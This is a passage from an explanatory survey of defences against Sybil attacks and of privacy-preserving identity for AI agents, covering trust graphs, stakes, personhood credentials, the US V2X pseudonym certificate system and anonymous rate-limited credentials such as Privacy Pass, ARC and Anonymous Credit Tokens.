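In the maximum-flow calculation, each endorsement is a pipe that can carry one unit, and an agent's score is the amount that can flow to it from the hotel. C scores two, with one unit arriving through A and one through B. M scores one because it has only one pipe from outside.

Under this last measure, M can pass its unit on to any of the fake names, so each one scores 1 when the hotel looks it up separately. If the hotel holds one room without a deposit for every agent that scores at least 1, the attacker gets 101 rooms. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, add up the scores of all the attacker's names and compare the total with what the attacker earned honestly. Maximum flow fails this test because the total grows with every new name. If the hotel instead calculated the flow to all applicants together,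 the attacker's names would have to share one unit. With the walk from the hotel, Hopcroft and Sheldon's bounds limit the combined score of the 100 extra names to about 1.2, however the attacker arranges them.

Sources disagree on whether maximum flow protects the ranking. Stannat and colleagues say it does, while Loiseau says it protects only the scores. The example supports Loiseau. B could keep the hotel's endorsement under one name and move its own endorsement of C to a second name that nobody trusts. B's score would stay at 1, but C's would fall from 2 to 1. Loiseau lists PathRank, which is based on the shortest chain of trust, as protecting both the scores and the ranking. But C and M are both two steps from the hotel in this network, so a hotel that only counted steps could not tell them apart.

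### Trust graphs in large networks

EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed for file-sharing networks in 2003, starts from a chosen group instead of a single hotel. Each member divides its trust among the members that served it well. The system then calculates everyone's score from

t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap.

Here t is the list of scores, C records how each member divides its trust, and p divides a fixed share a among members the designers trust from the start. A member's score depends on the scores of those who trust it. Fake names that trust only each other get nothing unless some trust reaches them from outside. If it does, they can keep it circulating among themselves.

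EigenTrust depends on the choice of that first group, so the network is not fully decentralised, as Stannat and colleagues point out. It also needs names to last. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) notes that EigenTrust and similar systems assume fairly stable identities and don't directly deal with agents whose code changes.

SybilGuard, which Yu and colleagues published in 2006, uses friendships between people. An attacker can create any number of fake people and link them to each other, but must persuade a real person to accept each link into the honest part of the network. Each participant traces a long route from friend to friend, and a verifier accepts a newcomer whose route crosses its own. For each link by which a route can arrive, everyone fixes in advance the link by which it will leave. The attacker's routes that enter through the same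 friendship therefore all follow the same path from there, and the people along that path register only a limited number of names for it.

With n honest participants, SybilGuard lets in a number of fake names proportional to √n × log n for each friendship between an honest participant and the attacker. SybilLimit, from 2008, uses many short routes instead of one long one and reduces this growth to log n. In a network of a million users, that means between 10 and 30 fake names per friendship, while SybilGuard's bound is roughly √n, or 1,000, times higher.

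Both methods assume that attackers have few friendships with real people and that a short random route can lead almost anywhere in the honest network. But attackers can gain more friendships if people accept requests from strangers. Short routes can also stay inside close-knit groups with few outside ties, so the verifier may reject members of those groups. The methods also cannot stop many attackers who each use only a few fake names.

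An agent can earn an endorsement by completing one small task properly, so links to honest parties are easier to get than friendships. Whoever calculates the scores in a trust graph can also see who has dealt with whom. An agent also loses endorsements when it changes its name. If B took a new name every week, the hotel's endorsement would stay with the old one, and C would lose half of its support.

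### Paying for each name

A market can make fake names expensive, without anyone having to identify their owner, by requiring a fee or a refundable stake for each name. A fee limits how many names an attacker can buy in total, while a stake limits how many they can hold at once. At $50 per name, an attacker with $5,000 could buy 100 names if the money is a fee, or hold 100 at a time if it is a stake returned when each name expires. If names last one day, the same $5,000 in stakes covers 3,000 names over 30 days. A market with short-lived names would therefore have to hold each stake well beyond the name's expiry, which would also give victims time to complain.

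Like Douceur's storage test, a stake works even if names arrive one by one, because money that backs one name can't back another at the same time. But a wealthy attacker can still afford more names than a hobbyist. Bitcoin doesn't count names. Its miners earn influence roughly in proportion to their computing power, so splitting it among 100 names gains them nothing. That is acceptable for maintaining a ledger, but less so for hotel reviews, where the richest reviewer would have the most votes.

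### One name per person

Everyone has exactly one body, which makes bodies a better resource to test than computing power or money. Ford and Strauss proposed in 2008 that people get their online names at "pseudonym parties". Everyone who wants a name goes to a venue at the same time, so nobody can attend two, and the organisers give each person one token without asking who they are. These parties satisfy Douceur's requirements of equal resources and simultaneous tests, but they require everyone to travel.

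The tokens have to expire at the next party. Otherwise, someone who attended both would have two valid names. Anyone who misses a party has to wait for the next, and people who are ill, in prison or far from a venue may never get a name.

World ID, a system developed by the company Tools for Humanity, uses a device called the Orb to photograph a person's irises and convert the images into a unique code. Because people enrol at different times, the system needs a lasting record to compare newcomers with, so that it can detect anyone who returns for a second credential. The code comes from irises, which a person cannot replace as they could a stolen password.

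Either way, the result is a personhood credential, which shows that its holder is a distinct human without revealing which one. Combined with methods such as Chaum's blind signatures, it can give each person one name per website that the issuer cannot trace. People can still sell or lend their credentials, and anyone who uses an agent has a legitimate reason to let software use theirs. A website may be unable to tell whether an agent using a credential belongs to the credential's holder or to a stranger who rented it.

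### Counting owners instead of agents

A limit of one name per person works poorly for agents, because one person may legitimately run many. A traveller could have one agent comparing flights while another negotiates with hotels, and each might start several more. A company might run thousands. Copying an agent costs almost nothing, and its owner can pass a resource test by renting computing power for a few minutes. A test that only humans can pass would also exclude honest agents.

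The alternative is to let parties have as many agents as they like but tie each agent to a verified principal or operator. Suppose an agent that sells hotel rooms has 40 endorsements from other agents, and a competitor has nine. A checking service finds that 36 of the 40 come from agents with the same principal, and the other four from agents with four different principals. If the service counts each principal once, the first agent has five endorsements and ranks below the competitor, whose nine come from nine principals. The 36 agents can keep working, but their endorsements count as one. Researchers have measured this kind of rating fraud in an open market of agents.

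The service has to decide which agents' opinions to combine into one vote. If it grouped agents by operator, a company that runs assistants for a million travellers would get a single vote, even though its customers' experiences are independent. If it groups them by principal, an attacker can get extra votes by registering shell companies, at $100 per vote where registration costs $100. The service could also give additional endorsements from the same principal a small weight instead of none, since 36 departments of a large firm may have learned more about a seller than one has.

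Such checks depend on someone verifying the principals, as Douceur's argument predicts. Zhang and colleagues call Sybil attacks a basic threat to open agent networks, which they say still need a systematic way to bind together a responsible user, the agent's code and an identity that others can hold to account. They propose a method that records the identity on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. So far, they have measured the overhead of verification in a prototype and simulated how well their reputation scores withstand colluding agents. They leave calibrating the penalties and testing with larger and more varied workloads for later.

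Technical standards are at an early stage too. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that only 2 of the 13 standards written specifically for AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain were final. The paper's own formal model describes an agent by its identifier, keys, capabilities, underlying AI model and degree of autonomy, but has no entry for an owner, so two agents of the same party would look unrelated. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists identity standards for agents among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies need to fill. It notes that agents on the open internet meet without a central authority, and that a business that deploys one agent cannot impose such standards on the others.

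### Honest agents that look like a crowd

Rotating names makes honest agents look like a Sybil attack. If 300 travellers' agents each take a new name for every booking, the hotel sees 300 names with no history or endorsements, just as it would if one attacker had created them all. The hotel could turn them all away or ask for evidence that each name belongs to a different party.

Douceur described an early case of this conflict. A storage system called CFS identified each machine partly by its internet address, so it relied on the organisations that allocate addresses to limit how many names a party could have. An unrelated proposal to add privacy extensions to a new version of the internet protocol would have let machines change their addresses, which would have removed much of the central control that CFS depended on.

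The defences differ in how long they need a name to last and in what they reveal:

| Defence | Lifetime of a name | Who can link a party's names | Who bears the sanction | Privacy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource tests | Any, if the holder repeats the test | Nobody | The name only | Little |
| Trust graph | Long enough to gather endorsements | Nobody, but everyone can follow a lasting name | The name and its record | Who has dealt with whom |
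| Stake | Any, if the deposit outlasts the name | Whoever can trace the payments | Whoever paid the deposit | Payment records |
| One name per person | Until the credential expires | The issuer, unless it signs blindly | The person, until they can get a new credential | Attendance or body measurements |
| Verified principal | One task or longer | Whoever keeps the list of principals | The principal | The list, if it leaks or an authority demands it |

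Only the last of these lets honest parties use a new name for every task while still allowing someone to count them. An issuer could check each traveller once, then give them ten single-use names a day, each with a signature that shows only that the issuer approved it. An attacker who wanted 300 names in a day would then have to pass the issuer's check as 30 different travellers.

The limit has to cover both names that are valid at the same time and names used one after another. Connected cars, for instance, hold several valid pseudonyms at once, and a single car that used them all together could imitate a traffic jam. If the issuer keeps a list of which names it gave to whom, it can also link a misused name to its owner. If it keeps no list, it can still limit the supply of names, but it needs another way to stop an offender from using the rest of the day's ten names.

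## Connected cars: weekly pseudonyms that can be linked after misbehaviour

A US safety network for cars gives each car a stock of short-lived names and divides the records of which car received which names among several organisations, so that none of them can track a driver alone. Cars in the network broadcast their position, speed and recent path up to ten times a second, and other cars use these messages to warn their drivers of a collision. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes how a car can trust such "vehicle-to-everything" (V2X) messages from unknown senders. A consortium of carmakers developed the system with the US Department of Transportation.

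Every message carries a digital signature and a certificate, a credential showing that the system has approved the signing key. If a car used the same certificate all its life, anyone with receivers in several places could trace its journeys. If a trace begins and ends at the same two places every day, those are probably the driver's home and workplace. A receiver can pick up the messages from about a kilometre away in good conditions and 300 metres in heavy traffic, according to *Privacy by Design Aspects of C-V2X* (2020), a white paper from 5GAA, an association of carmakers and telecommunications companies. A reasonably large organisation could afford a network of receivers, though most individuals could not.

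But if nobody could ever link the messages, a car could send false ones without consequence. Brecht and colleagues give the example of a car that reports itself three metres to the side of its true position, which sets off collision warnings in oncoming traffic. The design assumes that messages only trigger warnings and never steer or brake a car, so the main danger is that drivers who get too many false warnings switch the system off. The compromise is what 5GAA calls conditional anonymity, in which a car is anonymous among the others until it breaks the rules.

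### One enrolment, twenty names a week

A car enrols once, in a secure setting. An enrolment authority confirms that the device in the car is of a certified type and issues an enrolment certificate. The car uses this certificate only to obtain pseudonym certificates from the system. The pseudonym certificates, which are used on the road, contain nothing that identifies the car or its owner.

The car receives at least 20 pseudonym certificates for each week, all valid for the whole week. It stores one to three years' supply, because most cars cannot connect to the system often. At 20 a week, three years' supply is 3,120 certificates. In an earlier field test, each certificate was valid for only one five-minute period, so a year's supply was 105,120. Three years' supply would have taken up too much of the car's memory, and more than 95% of the certificates would have expired unused, because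 the average commuter drives for less than an hour a day.

Because the stock is smaller, cars reuse their certificates. A car that is driven for an hour on each of five days and changes certificates every five minutes needs 60 changes, so it uses each certificate three times. An observer can link those three uses to one another, but not to anything the car sends in another week.

Changing pseudonyms also doesn't stop an observer who hears every message from tracking a car, because the observer can link each reported position to the next. The messages also include the car's length and width. The design assumes that an eavesdropper's coverage has gaps, and that a car that changes its pseudonym in a gap won't be recognised when it leaves. Brecht and colleagues aim only to avoid making drivers easier to track than they already are.

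### Who knows what

The organisations that run the system each hold part of the information needed to trace a car:

| Organisation | What it knows | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Location proxy | The car's network address | The contents of the car's requests |
| Registration authority | Which enrolled car is asking for certificates | The certificates the car receives |
| Pseudonym issuer | The contents of every certificate | Which car receives it, and which others go to the same car |
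| Two linkage authorities | One half each of a marker in every certificate | The other half |
| Misbehaviour authority | The messages that other cars report | Which certificates belong together, unless the others help |

The registration authority handles requests for certificates that it must not be able to recognise later. Brecht and colleagues solve this with a method they call butterfly keys. The car picks a secret number a and sends the registration authority the matching public key A and a formula f. The authority uses these to calculate as many new public keys as it needs, but only the car can calculate the private keys a + f(1), a + f(2) and so on. The authority mixes the keys with those of other cars, in batches of up to 10,000 requests or a day's worth, and passes them one at a time to the pseudonym issuer. The issuer adds a random number c to each key, so that the registration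 authority would not recognise it on the road, then encrypts the finished certificate for the car. The final private key for the first certificate is a + f(1) + c, and the others follow the same pattern.

The division works only if separate organisations run these parts. The registration authority and the pseudonym issuer could together work out which car holds which certificate, and so could a government that can demand both sets of records. The pseudonym issuer and either linkage authority could together link all of a car's certificates.

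### Two seeds and a marker

The marker in each certificate, called a linkage value, makes it possible to revoke thousands of certificates at once. Each linkage authority starts with a random secret number for the car, its seed, and replaces it every week with a hash of the old one. A hash is a calculation that anyone can do forwards but nobody can feasibly reverse. For week i and certificate number j, the first authority calculates

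s₁(i) = H(ID₁, s₁(i − 1)) and p₁(i, j) = F(s₁(i), ID₁, j).

Here s₁ is the seed, ID₁ is the authority's own identification number, and H is the hash, cut to 16 bytes. F uses the seed as the key of a cipher to turn the certificate's number into nine random-looking bytes. The second authority does the same with its own seed to get p₂(i, j). The pseudonym issuer then combines the two results into the linkage value

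v(i, j) = p₁(i, j) ⊕ p₂(i, j).

The symbol ⊕ means the issuer compares the two numbers digit by digit in binary and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. If the first authority supplies 1011 and the second 0110, the certificate carries 1101. Knowing 1011 doesn't help the first authority find that certificate on the road, because without the second authority's number, every linkage value is equally likely.

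Suppose the misbehaviour authority revokes a car in week 40. It publishes both of the car's seeds for that week, and every other car uses them to calculate the revoked car's 20 linkage values and ignores any message that carries one. In week 41 the other cars hash each seed once and calculate that week's 20 values. Nobody can use the published seeds to identify the car's certificates from earlier weeks, because that would mean reversing the hash. Even if the car began sending false messages in week 37, its journeys in weeks 37 to 39 stay as private as before.

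The protection is weaker within week 40, because the seeds expose all 20 of that week's certificates, including those the car used before the revocation. If the revoked car keeps broadcasting, anyone with the list can follow it until its certificates run out.

Each revoked car takes up 40 bytes in the revocation list, however many certificates it has left. Its entry consists of two 16-byte seeds and the two authorities' four-byte identification numbers. Listing each of 3,120 certificates by an eight-byte code instead would take almost 25,000 bytes per car. For 10,000 revoked cars, the list would then be about 250 megabytes rather than 400 kilobytes.

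Two cars can get the same linkage value by chance, and if one of them is revoked, other cars will also ignore some of the innocent car's messages. With 250 million cars and 40 certificates each per week, Brecht and colleagues expect about one such match a year. As long as fewer than 1% of cars are revoked, a match should affect an innocent car less than once a century.

### From a complaint to a revocation

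Revocation starts with other cars and requires the help of several organisations:

1. A car that receives an implausible message encrypts a report for the misbehaviour authority, including the message and its certificate. The report travels through the location proxy and the registration authority, which mixes it with others so that the misbehaviour authority cannot trace the reporting car's route.
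2. The misbehaviour authority may want to know whether two reported certificates belong to one car. It gets the encrypted halves of their linkage values from the pseudonym issuer and shows them to one of the linkage authorities, which can answer with a simple yes or no.
3. If the misbehaviour authority decides to revoke the car, the pseudonym issuer gives it a code for the original certificate request. The registration authority uses the code to find the enrolment certificate and bars it from obtaining new pseudonyms, without telling the misbehaviour authority which car it is.
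4. The two linkage authorities look up the car's seeds for the current week, and the misbehaviour authority publishes them.

Nobody ever needs the driver's name. The sanction falls on the car, which can still drive, but other cars ignore its messages. A faulty sensor can get a car revoked just as deliberately false messages can, and the car's owner has to deal with it. The system cannot undo a revocation, so someone has to wipe the device and enrol it again in a secure setting.

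### A dishonest misbehaviour authority

The second step gives the misbehaviour authority a way to learn about cars that have done nothing wrong. *Protecting Vehicular Networks Privacy in the Presence of a Single Adversarial Authority* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2017) examines an earlier description of the system and assumes a simple rule, under which the authority revokes a car once a set number of different cars have accused it. To apply the rule, the authority has to know whether three accusations under three names came from three cars or from one. If a linkage authority answers by grouping all the names by car, it also reveals which names belong to each accuser and to each car with only a single complaint against it.

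The misbehaviour authority could also cheat. If the rule requires three accusers and a car has one, the authority can invent two more and demand the car's seeds.

Chen and colleagues propose that the linkage authority count the accusations against each car. It would add a little random noise to each count, then return a table of the counts with a random label for each car. The misbehaviour authority could then no longer tell which row its own invented accusation had changed. The method stopped the leak in traffic simulations. But noise that hides one accusation can also push a count over a low threshold, so the method suits rules that require many accusers better than rules that require three.

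Brecht and colleagues recommend that the pseudonym issuer and the linkage authorities limit how many questions they answer, log them and submit to regular audits. They do not settle what the linkage authorities should be allowed to disclose.

### Long lists and late deliveries

Each car must be able to store entries for at least 10,000 revoked cars, which is 0.004% of a fleet of 250 million. If 1% of the fleet were revoked, the list would have 2.5 million entries and take 100 megabytes. Cars with less memory would have to keep only the most important entries, such as those for cars nearby or for serious misconduct, and the 2018 design does not settle how to rank them. Because the entries are compact, the receiving car also has to do more calculation, producing 200,000 linkage values a week for 10,000 revoked cars. Scopelliti, Baumann and colleagues object in *Efficient and Timely Revocation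 of V2X Credentials* (2024) that this delays the decision whether to accept a message.

A revocation list also protects only the cars that have received it. Cars could pass it on as they meet, and in one simulation cited by Brecht and colleagues, a single roadside transmitter was enough to supply the Zurich area within a few hours. But a car that has been in a garage for a month will still have an old list when it comes out. The European standard avoids this problem by letting pseudonyms expire instead of revoking them, but a malicious car can then keep operating until its last pseudonym expires.

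Scopelliti and colleagues propose that the revoked car delete its own credentials. A protected chip in the car holds the keys and erases them when ordered to, even if an attacker controls the rest of the car. In earlier versions, the chip also erased the keys if it stopped receiving regular signals from the authority, but an attacker could get around that by blocking the order and letting the regular signals through. In the new design, the chip relies on time signals from the authority instead of the car's own clock. They used a program for checking security protocols to prove that revocation takes effect within a fixed time, even if an attacker delays or blocks the order. The guarantee fails if an attacker extracts the keys from the chip, because the attacker can then ignore any order to erase them.

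### One car posing as twenty

A car's 20 weekly certificates are all valid at once, so an attacker who gains control of its keys can pose as 20 cars. The attacker could fake a traffic jam, or accuse an innocent car often enough to have its certificates revoked. Brecht and colleagues accepted this risk to waste fewer certificates. A linkage authority can confirm that the 20 certificates belong to one car, but only after someone becomes suspicious.

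The remedy is to issue pseudonyms whose lifetimes don't overlap, so that a car has only one valid pseudonym at any moment. This is harder with several issuers, because a car could ask two of them for pseudonyms covering the same hour. *SECMACE* (Khodaei, Jin and Papadimitratos, 2017) prevents this with tickets. A car first requests a ticket from the authority that holds its long-term registration, then exchanges it for pseudonyms at an issuer, which doesn't learn the car's identity. The authority records each car's tickets and refuses to issue two for the same period.

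Pseudonyms that are valid one after another can be easier to link, however. If one expires at 10:07 and another becomes valid at 10:07, an observer may guess that they belong to the same car. Khodaei and colleagues therefore set lifetimes by a policy that keeps the timing from revealing which pseudonyms belong together. In their design, cars also fetch pseudonyms as needed instead of storing years' worth, so they must connect more regularly than the American design assumes.

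### Making names in the car, and a smaller marker

Some newer applications would need far more than 20 pseudonyms a week. *Flexible Non-interactive Short-term Implicit Certificate Generation for VANETs* (Liu, Lu and Pan, 2024) cites a recommendation that cars change pseudonyms after about every 100 messages. At ten messages a second, that means a new pseudonym every ten seconds, or 360 in an hour's drive. Someone who drives only at weekends may not need 20. The paper's scheme lets each car make its own short-term certificates from the ones it has received. The issuer signs the fixed details, such as the expiry date, in a way that lets the car replace the rest without invalidating the signature.

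A car that can create pseudonyms at will can use several at once to pose as many cars. Khodaei and colleagues had already raised this objection to earlier schemes in which cars certified their own pseudonyms. Liu and colleagues assume that enrolled cars may be curious about others but follow the protocol, so their analysis doesn't cover a driver who uses many pseudonyms to fake a traffic jam.

*Pseudorandom pseudonym implicit certificates for network-efficient V2X communications* (Trabucco and Ferretti, 2026) proposes dropping the linkage value. The issuer instead derives all of a car's certificates from one master certificate. To revoke the car, the issuer publishes the master for the current week, which lets other cars work out that week's certificates and all later ones. An entry in the revocation list shrinks from 320 bits to 256, and each message becomes 66 bits shorter.

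That saves about 4% of a typical 200-byte message. But the design has no separate linkage authorities, so the single organisation that issues the certificates can link all of a car's certificates, even if the car hasn't misbehaved. Trabucco and Ferretti leave a version with several authorities for future work. Without one, the proposal gives up the main protection against insiders to save a little bandwidth.

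### How far the system has come

The American design was meant for 300 million vehicles and some 300 billion certificates a year. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed in January 2017 to require the broadcasts in new cars and other light vehicles but withdrew the proposal in November 2023, so carmakers that take part do so voluntarily. The withdrawal notice, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2023), cites a new communications protocol and a change in the rules for the radio band.

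Deployment is still early. 5GAA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a district in Atlanta as the first of its kind in the United States and lists credential management among the obstacles to a full rollout. ISO/TC 204's *US SCMS Manager Policy* sets out which devices in North America may receive certificates and how to revoke them. The European Union wrote its own central policy, and 5GAA's *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* argues that a policy accepted by many carmakers and transport agencies would help North America too. ISS, which issues certificates commercially, advertises a service covering North America, Europe and China. But no country has yet tested the revocation system at close to the scale Brecht and colleagues designed it for.

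### What agents have in common with cars, and what they lack

Like a car receiving a message from a stranger, a hotel dealing with an unknown agent needs to know that someone has vetted the agent and that its principal has something to lose. Suppose a traveller enrols once and the agent receives 20 booking identifiers a week. After the agent books twelve rooms by mistake, the hotel reports the identifier, and two linkage authorities release the seeds for that week. Every hotel can then turn away the traveller's later identifiers without learning who the traveller is or where the agent booked last month.

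Agents have an advantage over cars because they are almost always online. Brecht and colleagues acknowledge that cars could do without revocation lists if they could fetch new certificates frequently, since the system could refuse to issue them to offenders.

The 3,120 certificates belong to one device in one car, and the device keeps its keys in secure hardware. A driver who wants to escape a revocation has to get the device enrolled again or find another car. An AI agent isn't tied to a physical device in this way, so enrolment has to be tied to its principal or operator, as with Friedman and Resnick's permanent names. Even then, an operator could give one agent's 20 identifiers to 20 copies working in different places.

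Some false messages from cars can also be detected because they describe something physically impossible. If a car reports a speed of 600 miles an hour, an example Chen and colleagues use, the misbehaviour authority can reject the message without asking anybody else. But a hotel that receives two bookings for the same night cannot tell from the bookings alone whether the agent is faulty or the traveller is bringing a friend. An authority for agents would have to hear the traveller's side before publishing any seeds, and the agent could keep making bookings in the meantime.

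## Anonymous credentials: limits and bans without a lasting name

The car network relies on organisations that can link a car's names after misconduct. With anonymous credentials, nobody can link an agent's visits, including the issuer. A website can still restrain an agent, without ever learning which one misbehaved, by limiting how much each credential can do or refusing to renew it.

### One check, one token

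Privacy Pass, the most widely used system of this kind, began in 2018 as a way to spare users of the Tor anonymity network from endless CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. *Anonymous credentials* (2026), a primer on a cryptography blog, lists versions from Apple, Google, Cloudflare and the Brave browser. It works in four steps:

1. A user passes a check, such as solving a CAPTCHA or logging in to an AI platform.
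2. The user's software picks a long random serial number. The issuer signs it blindly, by Chaum's method, without seeing it.
3. The software shows the number and the signature to a website.
4. The website checks the signature and makes sure that nobody has used the number before.

Each token works only once, so two visits share no number, and the issuer can't recognise the token either. The issuer sets a limit by rationing tokens. If each user of an AI platform can get 100 tokens a day, each can make 100 requests a day.

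Timing can weaken this protection, as it can with Friedman and Resnick's permanent names. Some sites ask for a token that the user obtains during the visit, and a company that runs both the issuer and the site could match the time the token was issued with the time the site received it. According to the blog, this would probably be hard at Cloudflare, which handles hundreds of thousands of transactions a second, but a quick test of the idea gave mixed results.

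Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) argues that single-use tokens are a poor fit for agents. Cloudflare sells bot controls and helps write the standards in this field, so it has a commercial interest in the question. Its first objection is the amount of traffic needed to issue the tokens. Each one takes about half a kilobyte, so issuing 100 a day to each of 10,000 users would take 500 megabytes a day.

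Tokens also can't enforce a separate limit at each site. If a platform wants to allow 100 requests at each of 50 hotels, it has to issue 5,000 tokens, and a user could use them all at one hotel. The issuer can't cancel individual tokens once it has handed them out. A hotel can refuse an abusive request, but the user still has the rest of the day's tokens.

### A hundred uses from one credential

An Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential (ARC) replaces the stack of tokens with one credential that works a fixed number of times. The method, which Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez (2026), in *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography*, specify in full, runs as follows for a limit of 100:

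1. The agent's software picks a secret number m and sends it to the issuer in disguised form. The issuer certifies the disguised number with its private key, and the software removes the disguise.
2. For each request, the software takes the next unused number n between 0 and 99 and calculates a tag, (m + n)⁻¹ × T. The value T comes from public information, such as the site's name and the date.
3. The software sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is that the issuer certified m, that the tag comes from m and n, and that n is below 100.
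4. The site checks the proof and compares the tag with those it has already seen.

A small example shows how a site detects overuse. Suppose the limit is three requests, m is 4, T is 3, and all calculations keep only the remainder after division by 11. A tag is valid if multiplying it by m + n leaves 3. The tags for n = 0, 1 and 2 are 9, 5 and 6, because 4 × 9, 5 × 5 and 6 × 6 all leave 3. A fourth request would have to reuse one of the three values of n and so repeat a tag. The site would refuse it and know that both requests with that tag came from the same agent. In the real system, nobody can feasibly work back from a tag to m.

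If T includes the date, the tags change daily, and a credential that lasts a month allows 100 new uses each day. If T includes the site's name, two sites that compare their tags find no match.

Cloudflare measured about 1.35 milliseconds of server time to issue a credential good for 1,000 uses, compared with 99 milliseconds for 1,000 tokens of the faster Privacy Pass type. Checking each use took longer, at 0.74 milliseconds compared with 0.06 for a token. The tested version did not yet include the zero-knowledge proof that n is below the limit. The issuer and the site must also share a private key, so a credential from Cloudflare would work only at sites behind Cloudflare.

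ARC caps abuse but can't end it, because a malicious user can keep making 100 requests a day at every site until the credential expires. Its future as a standard is also in doubt. The working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) stopped work on it in July 2026, according to the IETF's record for *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026). The group had found no attractive version that would stay unlinkable against a quantum computer. Someone could store today's requests and link them once such a computer exists.

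### Credit that a site can withhold

Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) let a site react to what an agent does. Each credential contains a balance and a serial number. To make a request, the agent reveals the serial number and proves that the balance covers the charge, without revealing the balance. The site checks that the serial number hasn't been used before, then issues a replacement credential with the remaining balance and a new serial number, without seeing either.

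The site can refund part of the charge. Suppose it deducts 10 credits for each request, then refunds nine if the request was ordinary and none if it was suspicious. With an opening balance of 109 credits, an agent can make 100 ordinary requests or 10 suspicious ones. If the site is sure that a request is part of an attack, it sends no replacement credential, so the agent has none to present with another request.

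But the site has to decide while it answers the request. A hotel may learn only a week later that a guest never arrived. By then the agent has exchanged its credential many times, and the hotel can't tell which current credential came from the one used for the booking.

An agent also has to wait for each replacement before its next request, so it cannot open ten pages of a site at once, which ARC allows. The server needs little time to check a request and issue the replacement. Cloudflare measured 1.8 milliseconds, so a million requests a day would occupy one processor for about half an hour.

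### One abuser among 10,000 users

Suppose an AI platform has 10,000 users and a hotel site wants to allow each of them 100 requests a day. One user tries to send a million. All the traffic comes from the platform's servers, and the site can't tell the users apart.

Without credentials, the site can only limit the platform as a whole. To honour the allowance for everyone, it has to accept up to a million requests a day. If the 9,999 honest users make ten requests each, the abuser can make the other 900,010. With a lower cap of 100,000, the abuser could use up the requests that honest users need, and blocking the platform would block every honest user too.

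| What the site uses | Abuser's requests in 30 days | Effect on the other 9,999 users |
|---|---|---|
| A cap of a million a day on the platform | About 27 million | None until the cap is full |
| A block on the platform | 0 | They lose access |
| Privacy Pass or ARC, 100 a day each | 3,000 | None |
| Credit tokens, with an attack recognised at the third request and a new credential each day | 90 | None, unless the site misjudges one of them |

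With any of these credentials, the site still can't tell whether today's abuser is the same user as yesterday's, so it can't lengthen the penalty for a repeat offence. It also can't tell the platform which user to expel. But it could send the platform the time and contents of the abusive request, and a platform that runs the agents on its own servers could search its records for the customer.

### Vouching for strangers

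In the example, the site trusts the platform to give each user one credential. A site on the open web often has no platform it can trust to do this. Schlesinger (2026) reported to a web standards group that developers sketched a design for such sites at a workshop Cloudflare hosted in London in May 2026. The participants counted AI agents in browsers as a kind of browser, so the design covers them too.

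In *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026), of Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare, describe the resulting system. An anchor, which is an organisation that already knows the user, grants an endorsement. The user's software redeems it with a moderator, which controls access to one or more sites, and gets a credential such as an ACT in return. The moderator learns only that one of the anchors on its list endorsed the user. It can then raise or lower the credential's hidden balance as it observes the user's conduct.

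An agent can present its user's credential. The site can't tell from the credential whether it is dealing with the agent or the user, and if the agent books twelve rooms, the user's standing suffers. A shared moderator could then also restrict the user's own browsing at every site it covers. Alternatively, the agent's operator can act as an anchor and endorse its own agents, which keeps their record separate from the user's.

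The design limits abuse only if endorsements are hard to collect. A malicious user who can make X requests before losing a credential and has E endorsements can make X × E requests in total. For example, a user who loses each credential at the third request and has endorsements from 20 organisations can make 60 requests.

A moderator can still sometimes link a user's sessions. The software can present a credential only once before it gets the replacement, so if a moderator challenges two sessions at the same moment and one fails to answer, both may belong to the same user. Network addresses and browser behavior can also link visits.

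### How often to renew

Whoever sets the renewal period decides how long abuse can continue under a credential that nobody can revoke, and how soon a banned user can return. For an average allowance of 100 requests a day, the choice looks like this:

| New credential every | Requests nobody can stop under ARC | Longest ban by withholding credit |
|---|---|---|
| Hour | About 4 | One hour |
| Day | 100 | One day |
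| 30 days | 3,000 | 30 days |

Frequent renewal therefore limits the damage from a bad or stolen credential, but it makes bans too short to have much effect. A site that wants to keep abusers away for a week needs an issuer that renews credentials no more than once a week, and even then the ban may still be shorter. If everyone's credentials renew at midnight, a user banned at 23:55 can return five minutes later. An abuser who knows the schedule can also use up one allowance just before midnight and the next just after.

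Longer periods make errors more serious. If a faulty agent gets a traveller banned for 30 days, the site can't look up the case, because it doesn't know which credential it refused to replace.

The length of the period also affects privacy. In *MoLE Protocols* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), each endorsement counts once per period, and the moderator keeps a list of those it has seen. Shorter periods keep that list small but divide users into smaller groups. If 240 people redeem an endorsement with a moderator on an average day, each hides among about 240 people with daily periods and about ten with hourly ones.

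### Bots that a site cannot list

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), an internet draft from April, applies these methods to bots in general. A bot's operator registers with an attester, which might require the operator to prove that it is a registered company, prove that it owns a domain name, or pay $100. The bot later proves to a site, in zero knowledge, that it has an attestation, and gets an ARC with a limit that the site chooses.

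To stop the bot from collecting several credentials, the proof includes a number calculated from the bot's secret, the site's domain name and the current period. A second attempt in the same period produces the same number, and the site refuses the attempt. The number is different at another site, so the two sites cannot match the numbers.

With this system a site can limit each bot's requests, treat bots differently from people, and admit only bots that meet some condition, such as belonging to a non-profit. The site cannot keep a list of particular bots to allow or block, or audit what one bot has done over time. Rescorla and Barnes call these gaps "intentional rather than a deficiency". If sites could recognise particular bots, a government site might block one that tracks law enforcement, a housing site might block one that tests for discrimination, and a shop might block one that compares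 prices.

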